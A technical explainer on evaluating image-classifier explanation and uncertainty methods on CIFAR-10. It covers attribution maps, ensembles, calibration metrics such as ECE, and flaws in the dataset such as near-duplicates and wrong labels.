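# Testing explanation and uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10

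## What explanation and uncertainty methods claim to do

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through many steps of simple arithmetic. The calculation uses millions of numbers, called weights, that are set by training on labelled examples. People can learn almost nothing from reading the weights, and the label alone doesn't show how far to trust it. Explanation methods try to show why a classifier gave its answer. Uncertainty methods attach a number to the answer that shows how likely it is to be wrong.

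Researchers often try new explanation and uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, each 32 by 32 pixels. Networks train quickly on such small images, which matters because some of the best tests require training a network many times. Before testing a method, researchers have to decide what it is supposed to achieve.

### From pixels to a prediction

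The network receives a CIFAR-10 photograph of a cat as 3,072 numbers, the red, green and blue brightness of each of 1,024 pixels. Its convolutional layers slide small filters over the image and record where each filter's pattern occurs. Between layers, a function called the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Later layers combine small patterns into larger ones, reducing the image to a few hundred numbers called features. The final layer turns the features into ten scores called logits, one for each class.

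A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the ten logits $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the logits are 4 for cat, 3 for dog, 1 for frog and 0 for each of the other seven classes. Their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1, 2.7 and 1 for each of the other seven, for a total of 84.4. Dividing each exponential by the total gives cat a probability of 0.65, dog 0.24, frog 0.03 and every other class about 0.01. The predicted class is cat, and its probability, 0.65, is the confidence.

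The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to every logit doesn't change them. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same positive number, which changes the confidence but not the predicted class. The ten probabilities always sum to one, so even a photograph of a house number, which belongs to none of the ten classes, gets a probability for each class, and the highest is sometimes large.

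### Methods that explain the answer

Most explanation methods for images produce an attribution map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. The simplest map is the input gradient, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used to highlight the areas of an image that matter for a given class. The gradient is the rate at which the logit for a class, such as cat, would change if a pixel value increased slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this rate for all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image.

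A gradient describes only tiny changes, and that is a real weakness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input. The output rises in step with the input until the input reaches 1, and then stays flat. Raising the input from 0 to 2 moves the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero, so the map gives the input no credit at all. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along the way from a baseline image $x'$, usually plain black, to the actual image $x$:

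$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

Here $i$ numbers the inputs, and $g_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient of the output $F$ with respect to input $i$ at the blended image $(1-\alpha)x' + \alpha x$. As $\alpha$ increases from 0 to 1, the image fades in from black. In the one-input example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is a half. Multiplying this by the input's change of 2 gives 1, which is the change in the output. The attributions always sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property known as completeness. With a black baseline, however, a black pixel has $x_i - x'_i = 0$ and so gets no credit, even in a picture of a black cat.

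Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at any ReLU whose input was negative. The guided version also blocks every negative signal, so the values that reach the pixels are no longer the gradient of the network's output.

SmoothGrad is meant to reduce the speckle in gradient maps. It adds random noise to the image, computes the map, repeats this many times and takes the mean. *SmoothGrad* (2017) also applies this averaging to Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. For plain gradient maps, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a blurred network, whose output for each image is the mean of the original network's outputs over noisy copies of that image. Averaging the absolute values instead does not give the gradient of any such network.

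Grad-CAM uses the output of the last convolutional layer, a stack of small grids that each record where some pattern occurs in the image. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero and enlarges the resulting map to the size of the image. In the ResNet-18 commonly used on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer convolutional network, the grids are 4 by 4, so each cell corresponds to an 8 by 8 block of pixels and the map shows little detail.

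LIME needs no gradients. It hides random sets of patches in the image, records the classifier's output each time, and fits a linear model that predicts this output from which patches were visible. The fit gives more weight to altered images that are closer to the original. Each patch's coefficient in the linear model is its attribution.

Some methods identify influential training images instead of influential pixels. For the cat image, such a method gives each training image a score that estimates how much the cat logit would have changed if the model had been trained without that image.

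### Methods that measure doubt

Softmax confidence is the uncertainty score that requires the least computation, since every classifier already produces it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, survey the alternatives, many of which use several predictions instead of one. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at prediction time, runs the same image through the network repeatedly and averages the results. A deep ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks, commonly five, trained separately from different random starting weights. Training five networks takes five times as much computation as training one. Gillis and Trappenberg treat deep ensembles as the standard to beat, because separately trained networks arrive at different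 solutions, while dropout only varies a single solution. They add that the ensemble's advantage shrinks once the single networks have properly calibrated confidence.

Comparing predictions from several networks makes it possible to distinguish two sources of uncertainty. If two networks each give the photograph 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog, their predictions match, and the uncertainty comes from the ambiguity of the image itself. This is called aleatoric uncertainty, and it would remain even with unlimited training data. If one network instead gives nearly 1 for cat and the other nearly 1 for dog, the average is the same, but the predictions differ because the training data was not enough to determine the answer. More data could reduce this second kind, called epistemic uncertainty.

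A standard formula splits total uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts, but Gillis and Trappenberg call this split a modelling convention, because the same uncertainty can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and epistemic under another. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset than CIFAR-10, and found none that separated the two in practice.

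Evidential networks are designed to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. They output an amount of evidence for each class, and these amounts define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. When the total evidence is low, epistemic uncertainty is high, regardless of which class has the most evidence. However, the scale of the evidence is hard to calibrate, and the basic version tends to be overconfident on images unlike any in the training data.

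Distance-based methods address that last case by comparing an image's features with those of the training images. For instance, they may measure how far the features lie from the centre of each class. A house number far from all ten centres gets a high uncertainty score even if its softmax confidence is 0.99. This works only if the network gives unusual images different features from ordinary ones, and several methods add constraints during training to achieve this.

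### From adjectives to measurable claims

Sources often sum up the benefit of such a method in a single adjective. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes SmoothGrad's maps as more interpretable than plain gradient maps and better aligned with human expectations. *SmoothGrad* itself credits the averaging with "visual coherence". Either description would be hard to disprove by experiment. Suppose a network recognises ships by the water around them. A map that marks the water would be accurate but look like a mistake, and anyone who preferred a map that marks the hull would be judging it by what people know about ships rather than by what the network uses. A faithful explanation may also be no use to a clinician if the model relies on cues that merely accompany the disease, as *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points out.

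"More reliable" has the same defect. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from five random seeds. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.034 for a single network, 0.021 with Monte Carlo dropout and 0.007 for a deep ensemble. They then mixed in photographs of house numbers and measured the AUROC, the probability that a random house number gets a higher uncertainty score than a random CIFAR-10 image. It was 0.893 for the single network, 0.884 with dropout and 0.924 for the ensemble. Dropout therefore brought confidence closer to accuracy but made no measurable difference to detecting house numbers, since the small drop was well within the spread between seeds. Whether dropout is "more reliable" than a single network depends on what the user wants it for.

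This also applies to methods other than dropout. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) ranked fourteen methods on CIFAR-10 in several ways. One ranking was based on how well a method's score detects images from other datasets. Another was based on how well it identifies images with high regret, meaning that the classifier's expected error is well above that of the best possible predictor. The correlation between these two rankings was 0.18 when the other dataset resembled CIFAR-10 and 0.04 when it did not, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation. Random variation is unlikely to explain the low correlations, since the regret rankings from two different seeds correlated at 0.93.

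The two adjectives therefore have to give way to narrower claims, each with an outcome that somebody can measure.

| Claim | What to measure | Where the right answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *Explanations* | | |
| Faithfulness to the model | Whether the output changes as the map predicts when the tester alters pixels | The network's output on the altered images |
| Recovery of a known cause | Whether the map marks a feature that the tester planted and the network uses | The tester, who planted it |
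| Prediction of retraining | Whether outputs shift as forecast when training leaves out the named images | Newly trained networks |
| Help to people | Whether people do a set task better with the explanation than without it | People's results on the task |
| *Uncertainty* | | |
| Confidence matches accuracy | Whether about 65% of predictions with confidence near 0.65 are correct | Test labels |
| Ranking of errors | Whether wrong predictions get higher uncertainty than right ones | Test labels |
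| Flagging altered or foreign images | Whether corrupted images, or images from another source, get higher uncertainty than ordinary ones | A record of each image's origin |
| Matching human disagreement | Whether the probabilities resemble the split of human votes on the same image | Many human labels for each image |

Even faithfulness can be measured in more than one way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three standard measures. Sufficiency keeps only the parts of the input that an explanation selects and checks that the model's score stays about the same. Comprehensiveness deletes those parts and checks that the score falls. Infidelity alters the input at random and takes the squared difference between the change in score that the attributions predict and the actual change. Shanklin and colleagues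 prove that any two of these measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

A toy cat detector shows how sufficiency and comprehensiveness can favor different explanations. Suppose its score starts at 0.1, gains 0.5 if at least one ear is visible, and gains 0.3 if the muzzle is visible, so that a full face scores 0.9. One explanation selects the left ear, another the muzzle. With only the left ear visible the score is 0.6, and with only the muzzle it is 0.4, so the ear does better on sufficiency. The muzzle does better on comprehensiveness, because deleting it lowers the score to 0.6, while deleting the left ear changes nothing as long as the right ear is still there. Both explanations are correct about the detector, but they rely on different meanings of "important". Shanklin and colleagues argue that choosing one meaning over another has to be justified by the setting: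 what the explanation is supposed to explain, the institutional rules it falls under and the values at stake.

### No labels for explanations

A prediction of "cat" can be checked against the image's label. A confidence of 0.65 can't be checked from one photograph, but it can be checked across several hundred predictions with confidence near 0.65, by seeing whether about 65% of them are correct. Attribution maps can't be checked in either way, because no dataset lists the true contribution of each pixel. Sarpong and Commey state that no ground-truth attribution exists. Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

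Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would separate a bad map from a misbehaving network or from side effects of altering the image. They considered removing the pixels that a map ranks highest and measuring the change in the score. If the score collapses when a cat's ears are blacked out, the ears may have mattered, or the training images may not have included cats with black squares on their heads. Outlines that people draw around the object do not help much either, because the background can also contribute to the prediction. In one example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a butterfly on a leaf, Integrated Gradients also picked out pixels on the leaf.

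Integrated Gradients is derived from axioms, which are properties that any sensible attribution should have, such as completeness. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original claims that the method is unique. They supply four sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. The attributions still depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey take a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input half the credit, but with a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the second input all of it. Both attributions are correct relative to their baselines, and the axioms don't determine which baseline a user should choose.

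A tester can create a known right answer by planting a cause. If the tester trains a network on pictures in which a small coloured square indicates the class, and confirms that the network relies on the square, then a map that misses the square is wrong. But this network is different from the one somebody wanted explained, and a method that finds a bright square may still miss the texture of fur.

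## CIFAR-10 and the datasets built around it

Between 3% and 8% of CIFAR-10's test images have a near-copy elsewhere in the dataset, and somewhat under 1% have a doubtful label. Many tests of uncertainty nevertheless assume that the test labels are correct and that the network has never seen the test images. These problems affect a small share of the images, but many of the differences between methods that researchers hope to measure are also small.

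### Where the images came from

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took the CIFAR-10 pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million web images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. The makers of Tiny Images had typed about 75,000 nouns into search engines and saved 1,000 to 2,500 results for each, many of which did not show the thing named. The CIFAR-10 team listed the nouns that belonged to each class, paid students to label the matching pictures, checked the students' work and removed near-duplicates by comparing pixel values.

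The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Krizhevsky explains on the dataset's web page that "truck" covers only big trucks and that no class includes pickup trucks. Recht and colleagues traced the images back to their search terms and found that the most common term for airplanes was "stealth bomber", with "stealth fighter" third. An attribution map that highlights a triangular outline in an airplane image may therefore accurately show what the network learned.

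The best classifiers now label almost the whole test set correctly. The Vision Transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached 99.50% in 2020, according to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025). *Efficient Adaptive Ensembling for Image Classification* (2022) reports 99.61% from a combination of two networks, and the leaderboard in OpenCodePapers' *image classification on cifar 10* lists no higher score. The Vision Transformer had first trained on a much larger photo collection, but Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, trained eleven fairly ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 alone, which scored between 83% and 94%.

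Less accurate networks are often more useful for testing uncertainty methods. A network with 94% accuracy makes 600 mistakes on the test set, while one with 99.61% makes about 39, which is very few for comparing how well two methods flag errors. Pretraining causes another problem, because the millions of photographs used for it may include images like those a tester presents as foreign.

### Near-copies of training images

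Comparing pixel values misses many copies, since shifting an image sideways by one pixel can change most of its values. Barz and Denzler (2019) compared features instead in *Do we train on test data?*. They trained a small network on the training images and used its features to find the most similar training image for each test image. One person then checked the pairs, starting with the most similar, and stopped after 20 unrelated pairs in a row. A pair counted as duplicates if both images came from the same camera shot, or if they were so alike that the difference showed only at second glance.

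In this search, Barz and Denzler found 286 test images with a duplicate in the training set and 39 with a duplicate inside the test set, together 3.25% of the test set. A ResNet-110, a 110-layer convolutional network, misclassified 5.3% of the full test set but none of the images with a duplicate in the training set.

Recht and colleagues counted about 800 near-duplicates, or 8%. They looked at more candidates, inspecting the ten training images nearest to each test image by pixel distance and the ten nearest by a measure of structural similarity. They also used a different criterion, counting two images as near-duplicates if they showed the same object in the same pose, even if the zoom, colour, stretch or position differed slightly. These two differences probably explain most of the gap between 3.3% and 8%. Most classifiers were 99% to 100% accurate on these 800 images too.

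Memorised duplicates raise confidence and accuracy together, so they can make a method look better without showing up as overconfidence. Suppose a network has 93% accuracy and 97% average confidence on ordinary test images, and an AUROC of 0.90 for detecting errors, meaning that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one with probability 0.90. If 8% of the test set is then replaced with near-duplicates of training images, all classified correctly with confidence near 1, accuracy rises to 93.6%, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 4 percentage points to 3.7, and the AUROC rises to about 0.91. Every method benefits somewhat, so rankings often stay the same. Distance-based methods may gain more, because the features of a near-duplicate lie very close to those of a training image.

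Duplicates also complicate tests of explanations. A network that has memorised a photograph may recognise it by an incidental background detail, and a faithful map would then mark that detail. Methods that identify influential training images have an unusually easy task, since the near-copy is the obvious candidate. Barz and Denzler list 59 duplicates for frogs and 11 for cats, and this unevenness could distort comparisons between classes.

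### Wrong labels

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a network to find suspicious labels and then asked people to check them. They trained the network on the training set, fine-tuned it on part of the test set and recorded its predictions for the rest. They repeated this with different parts until every test image had a prediction from a network that had not trained on it. From these predictions they estimated that 275 test labels were wrong. They selected the 275 images on which the probability of the given label fell furthest below that of another class, and showed each one to five crowd workers. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers saw the given class in the image.

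That left 54 errors, or 0.54% of the test set. Only 18 of them had a clear correction, where a majority of workers chose the class the network had proposed. Another 4 showed neither class, and the remaining 32 got no majority, so many of the "errors" are pictures that people can't make out.

The true rate is probably higher, because nobody checked the other 9,725 images. *LEMoN* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2024) shows mislabelled test images that Northcutt and colleagues had not flagged. Guo used CIFAR-10H, a companion set with about 50 human votes on each test image, and counted a label as wrong when the most common vote was for another class. This gives an error rate of 0.8%, or about 80 images. That figure is also uncertain, because the original labels started from a search term and may sometimes be right when most people misread the image.

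The most accurate classifiers disagree with fewer test labels than people do. On about 80 test images, people most often chose a class other than the official label. A network with 99.61% accuracy disagrees with the official label on only 39 images, so it must agree with that label on at least 40 of those 80 or so. Gains at this level may partly come from learning the habits of the original labellers.

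Wrong labels distort tests of error detection the most, and the distortion grows with the classifier's accuracy. An uncertainty method that gives a low uncertainty score to a correct prediction on a mislabelled image is penalised for missing an error. Guo found that 5.0% to 6.5% of the apparent mistakes made by single classifiers with 92% to 94.5% accuracy were on mislabelled images. Guo also trained simple classifiers on the features of networks pretrained on ImageNet, and collected the images for which these more accurate classifiers' predictions repeatedly differed from the labels. The strictest selections contained 13 to 36 images, about half of them mislabelled.

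Label errors also distort calibration tests. If a network confidently classifies the mislabeled images correctly, its measured accuracy is 0.5 to 0.8 points too low. The deep ensemble that Zamyatin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an average gap of 0.7 points between confidence and accuracy, which label errors alone could produce.

Rankings by accuracy are less sensitive to label errors. Northcutt and colleagues compared 13 pretrained CIFAR-10 models and found that correcting the labels did not change their overall order. On the mislabelled images, the smaller VGG-11 matched the corrected labels more often than VGG-19, and they calculate that it would overtake VGG-19 overall if the share of such images rose by 5%. This is weak evidence about CIFAR-10 because only 18 images were correctable.

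Pang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *When VLMs Meet Image Classification*, describe a different flaw, in which an image shows several classes but has only one label. Their examples come from CIFAR-100, a sister dataset with 100 classes. The problem seems rare in CIFAR-10, where none of the 54 errors fell into the category of images showing both classes.

A wrong label affects an attribution map when the tester computes the map for the labelled class. If a picture of a cat is labelled "dog", the map shows evidence for a dog that isn't there. Computing it for the predicted class instead avoids this.

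### The companion datasets

Other researchers have built sets that repair some of these flaws or add information that CIFAR-10 doesn't have.

| Dataset | Contents | What it makes testable |
|---|---|---|
| ciFAIR-10 | The 10,000 test images, with new pictures in place of the duplicates | Whether a result depends on memorised images |
| CIFAR-10.1 | About 2,000 new test images from the same source | Whether confidence stays accurate on new, ordinary pictures |
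| CIFAR-10-C | The test images with 15 types of corruption at five severities | Whether uncertainty rises as image quality falls |
| CIFAR-10H | About 51 human labels for each test image | Whether probabilities match human disagreement |
| CIFAR-10N | Three new human labels for each training image | How methods cope with realistic labelling mistakes, and whether they can find them |

To make ciFAIR-10, Barz and Denzler took replacement test images from Tiny Images, followed the original labelling instructions and compared each candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the existing data. They left the training set unchanged. Across six networks, the average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points, and only two networks, which had been 0.01 points apart, swapped places in the ranking.

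Memorisation explains only part of that rise. ResNet-110's error rate rose from 5.26% to 5.77%, which is 51 more mistakes. At most 325 images had changed, so the network got at least 16% of the replacements wrong. That is about three times its error rate on the original test set, so the replacements must be harder than the average CIFAR-10 picture.

CIFAR-10.1 has the same property. Recht and colleagues collected its images from the 25 most common search terms for each class. One of them picked about 9,000 candidates, another removed unclear ones, and they sampled from the rest so that each term was as common as in CIFAR-10. They ran no classifier until the set was complete. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) describes two versions that share 90% of their images. The original is v4, and v6 has exactly 200 images per class.

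All 30 classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested did worse on the new images. Typical ResNets fell from about 93% to 85% accuracy, and the best network fell from 97.1% to 93.0%, but the order of the classifiers hardly changed. Near-duplicates in the original test set can account for at most one point of the drop. Adding half of the new images to the training set barely improved accuracy on the other half, so the drop isn't simply due to unfamiliar kinds of images. Recht and colleagues attribute the rest to a small shift in the mix of images, despite their efforts to avoid one. CIFAR-10.1 is therefore a good test of whether confidence falls along with accuracy when the change is too subtle for anyone to flag. Researchers can't easily collect another such set, because Tiny Images has been retracted over the sensitive information it may contain, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's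 *CIFAR-10* page.

CIFAR-10-C consists of obviously corrupted versions of the original CIFAR-10 test images. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich applied three types of noise, four of blur, four weather-like effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital distortions (contrast, elastic warping, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every test image. The labels stay the same, so a tester can track accuracy and uncertainty as the corruption gets worse. However, the set inherits the original test images' wrong labels and their links to the training set.

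For CIFAR-10H, Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 people online. Each person sorted 200 test images into the ten classes, with no time limit and with the answer buttons in shuffled positions. An obvious image appeared after every 20 images as an attention check, and the team excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. This left 511,400 judgements, an average of 51 per image, with a range of 47 to 63. The small images were an advantage because people agree so closely about sharp ones that 50 judgements per image would reveal little. Even so, 51 judgements give only a rough estimate. If people in general would split evenly between cat and dog, the observed share for cat would typically differ from 50% by about 7 percentage points.

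CIFAR-10N does something similar for the training images, with labels from 747 annotators, according to *Coupled Confusion Correction* (2023). Researchers can choose between versions with different error rates. In the worst version, an image gets a wrong label if any of its three annotators made a mistake, which affects about 40% of the images. *On the Ramifications of Human Label Uncertainty* (Zhou, Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2022) found that a ResNet-18 trained on this version was less accurate and much less certain on corrupted images than one trained on the original labels. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) tested a label-auditing method on CIFAR-10N, with one annotator's labels as the ones to check and the original labels as the reference.

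### What one label and 1,024 pixels allow

Each CIFAR-10 image comes with only a class label, with no record of where the object is, which pixels belong to its ears or wheels, or whether it has fur. A tester has to draw outlines or add labels by hand before checking whether a map falls on the object, or whether an explanation in terms of "wings" is right. None of the five companion sets provides this information.

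The small size of the images makes retraining practical. For example, a tester who compares five attribution methods at five levels of pixel deletion, with five random seeds for each combination, has to train 125 new networks. That is realistic at 32 by 32 pixels but would take a great deal of computation for large photographs.

The drawback is that the maps are hard to read. A cat's ear may be only three or four pixels wide, so a map can't separate its edge from its fur, and viewers may not be sure what the picture itself shows. A larger network doesn't solve this. Several of the most accurate classifiers on the leaderboard take 224 by 224 pixel inputs, which means enlarging each CIFAR-10 image sevenfold in both directions. The resulting map has 50,176 values and looks much finer, but the enlarged image is still made from only 1,024 original pixels.

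## Testing whether confidence matches accuracy

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy at every level of confidence. With $y$ for the true class, $\hat y$ for the predicted class and $\hat p$ for the confidence, the condition is

$$P(y = \hat y \mid \hat p = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c.$$

Most CIFAR-10 papers test only this condition, which concerns the predicted class and ignores the other nine probabilities. Take a network that gives many images 0.65 for cat and 0.24 for dog. It passes if 65% of them are cats, even if all the others are frogs. Calibration for all ten classes rules that out. Among images that receive the same list of probabilities $q = (q_1, \dots, q_{10})$, every class must occur as often as the list states:

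$$P(y = k \mid p = q) = q_k \quad \text{for every } k \text{ and } q.$$

A test set of 10,000 images can't directly show whether all ten class probabilities are calibrated jointly, because hardly any two images get the same ten values. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes a weaker condition, class-wise calibration, which considers one class at a time. For example, 24% of the images given a probability of 0.24 for dog should be dogs.

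### Three scores for the same nine predictions

The usual measure for the predicted class is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the $n$ predictions into bins by confidence, usually 15 bins of equal width, and computes

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ is their average confidence. Pavlovic works through the formula with nine predictions and three classes. The table lists the predictions in order of confidence, with two other scores for each.

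| Cat | Dog | Toad | True class | Prediction | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.44 | cat | wrong | 3.00 | 1.36 |
| 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.12 | cat | right | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.03 | toad | wrong | 3.51 | 1.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.26 | dog | right | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.08 | dog | right | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.10 | cat | right | 0.25 | 0.07 |
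| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.83 | toad | right | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.00 | cat | right | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 | dog | wrong | 3.22 | 1.77 |
| | | | | **Average** | **1.30** | **0.60** |

With five equal-width bins, two predictions fall between 0.4 and 0.6. Their average confidence is 0.545 and one of them is right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.045. The four between 0.6 and 0.8 have a gap of 0.0625, and the three above 0.8 have a gap of 0.2. Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of 0.104. With ten bins, the same predictions have an ECE of 0.176, or 0.236 if the software puts the confidence of exactly 0.70 in the 0.7 to 0.8 bin.

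Log loss and the Brier score need no bins. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for image $i$, and $y_i$ is that image's true class, then

$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln p_{i y_i}, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sum_k \bigl(p_{ik} - \mathbf{1}[y_i = k]\bigr)^2,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y_i = k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both. In the table, the three wrong predictions account for 83% of the total log loss. Giving every class a probability of one third would score 1.10 on log loss and 0.67 on Brier, so the nine predictions beat this blind guess on the Brier score and lose to it on log loss. The Brier score for one image can't exceed 2, but log loss has no upper limit, and a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

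Both are proper scoring rules, which means stating the true probabilities gives the best score on average. Suppose 70% of the images of a certain kind are cats and the rest are dogs. Stating 0.7 for cat gives an average log loss of $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 = 0.61$. Stating 0.9 gives 0.76, and stating 0.5 gives 0.69.

### How much error chance produces

Even a perfectly calibrated network gets a positive ECE. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads differs from 50 by about four on average. The number of correct answers in a bin varies in the same way, and because the formula takes absolute values, the differences add up across bins instead of cancelling.

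Suppose a perfectly calibrated network labels the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It gives 9,000 of them a confidence near 0.99 and spreads the other 1,000 evenly over the ten bins between 0.27 and 0.93. In a bin of $n$ images with confidence near $c$, the number of correct labels differs from its expected value by about $0.8\sqrt{nc(1-c)}$ on average. That is 7.5 images for the 9,000 confident ones. It is between 2.4 and 4 images for each bin of 100, which adds up to about 36 over the ten bins. The total is 43 images out of 10,000, an ECE of 0.43%. The ECE would mostly fall between 0.3% and 0.5% across different test sets.

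The differences between methods can be much smaller than that. Zhao, Zhan and Shen (2026), in *Invertible Logits Transformation for Accuracy-Preserving Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration*, report CIFAR-10 results of 0.60%, 0.66% and 0.69% for the best three methods they compared. All three corrected the same networks, so their chance errors partly overlap, and the differences between them vary less than the separate figures. Still, differences of 0.03 to 0.09 points are hard to interpret when even a perfectly calibrated network would score about 0.4%. Averaging over more training runs reduces the scatter but not the upward bias. The bias matters most for well-calibrated networks, because in a bin with a real gap of 5 points between confidence and accuracy, chance is about as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it.

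Binning can also hide calibration errors. If half the images in the top bin have confidence 0.94 and accuracy 0.99, and the other half have confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.94, average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.965. The bin then contributes nothing to the ECE, although every confidence in it is off by 5 points. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* that averaging within bins conceals confident mistakes. But even a calibrated model makes some confident mistakes. In the example with 9,000 images near 0.99, about 90 of the predicted labels would be wrong if the model is calibrated. Distinguishing those 90 from the rest is a separate ability that ECE doesn't measure.

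### Better estimators and what they cost

The simplest change is to give every bin the same number of images. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found these equal-mass bins less biased than the usual equal-width ones, but they don't always help. In the example above, 15 bins of 667 images would again give a chance error of about 0.4%, because 13 of them would contain only images with confidence near 0.99, and each would add about two images' worth of error. The 1,000 less confident images would share the other two bins, where overconfidence and underconfidence can easily cancel out.

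Debiasing estimates how much of the error in each bin is due to chance and subtracts it. The tester still has to choose the number of bins, and the result for a well-calibrated network can be negative. A widely used version works only with squared gaps, so its values aren't comparable with the ECEs in most papers.

The smooth calibration error removes the bins. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, define it for predictions with two outcomes, which on CIFAR-10 can be "right" and "wrong". Let $a_i$ be 1 if prediction $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The smooth calibration error is

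$$\max_w \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w(\hat p_i)\,(a_i - \hat p_i),$$

where the weight $w$ lies between −1 and 1 and can't change faster than the confidence does. A standard optimisation routine for linear problems finds the best weights. The sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many images. The price is that the measure barely registers errors that change sign over a short range of confidence. In the example with confidences of 0.94 and 0.99, the two weights can differ by at most 0.05, and the smooth error comes to about 0.001 even though both groups are off by 0.05.

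*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) removes the upward bias with held-out data. It divides the test predictions into five parts and fits a model on four of them to estimate the true accuracy from the stated probabilities. For each prediction in the fifth part, it uses this estimate only to decide whether the confidence is too high or too low. If the confidence is too high, the prediction contributes $\hat p_i - a_i$ to an average, and if it is too low, $a_i - \hat p_i$. The procedure repeats this with each part held out in turn. Contributions average out to the true gap when the model picks the correct side and lower the result when it picks the wrong one. A calibrated network scores zero on average, because the held-out labels don't influence the choice of side. On average, V-ECE therefore never exceeds the true error, but it can be well below it.

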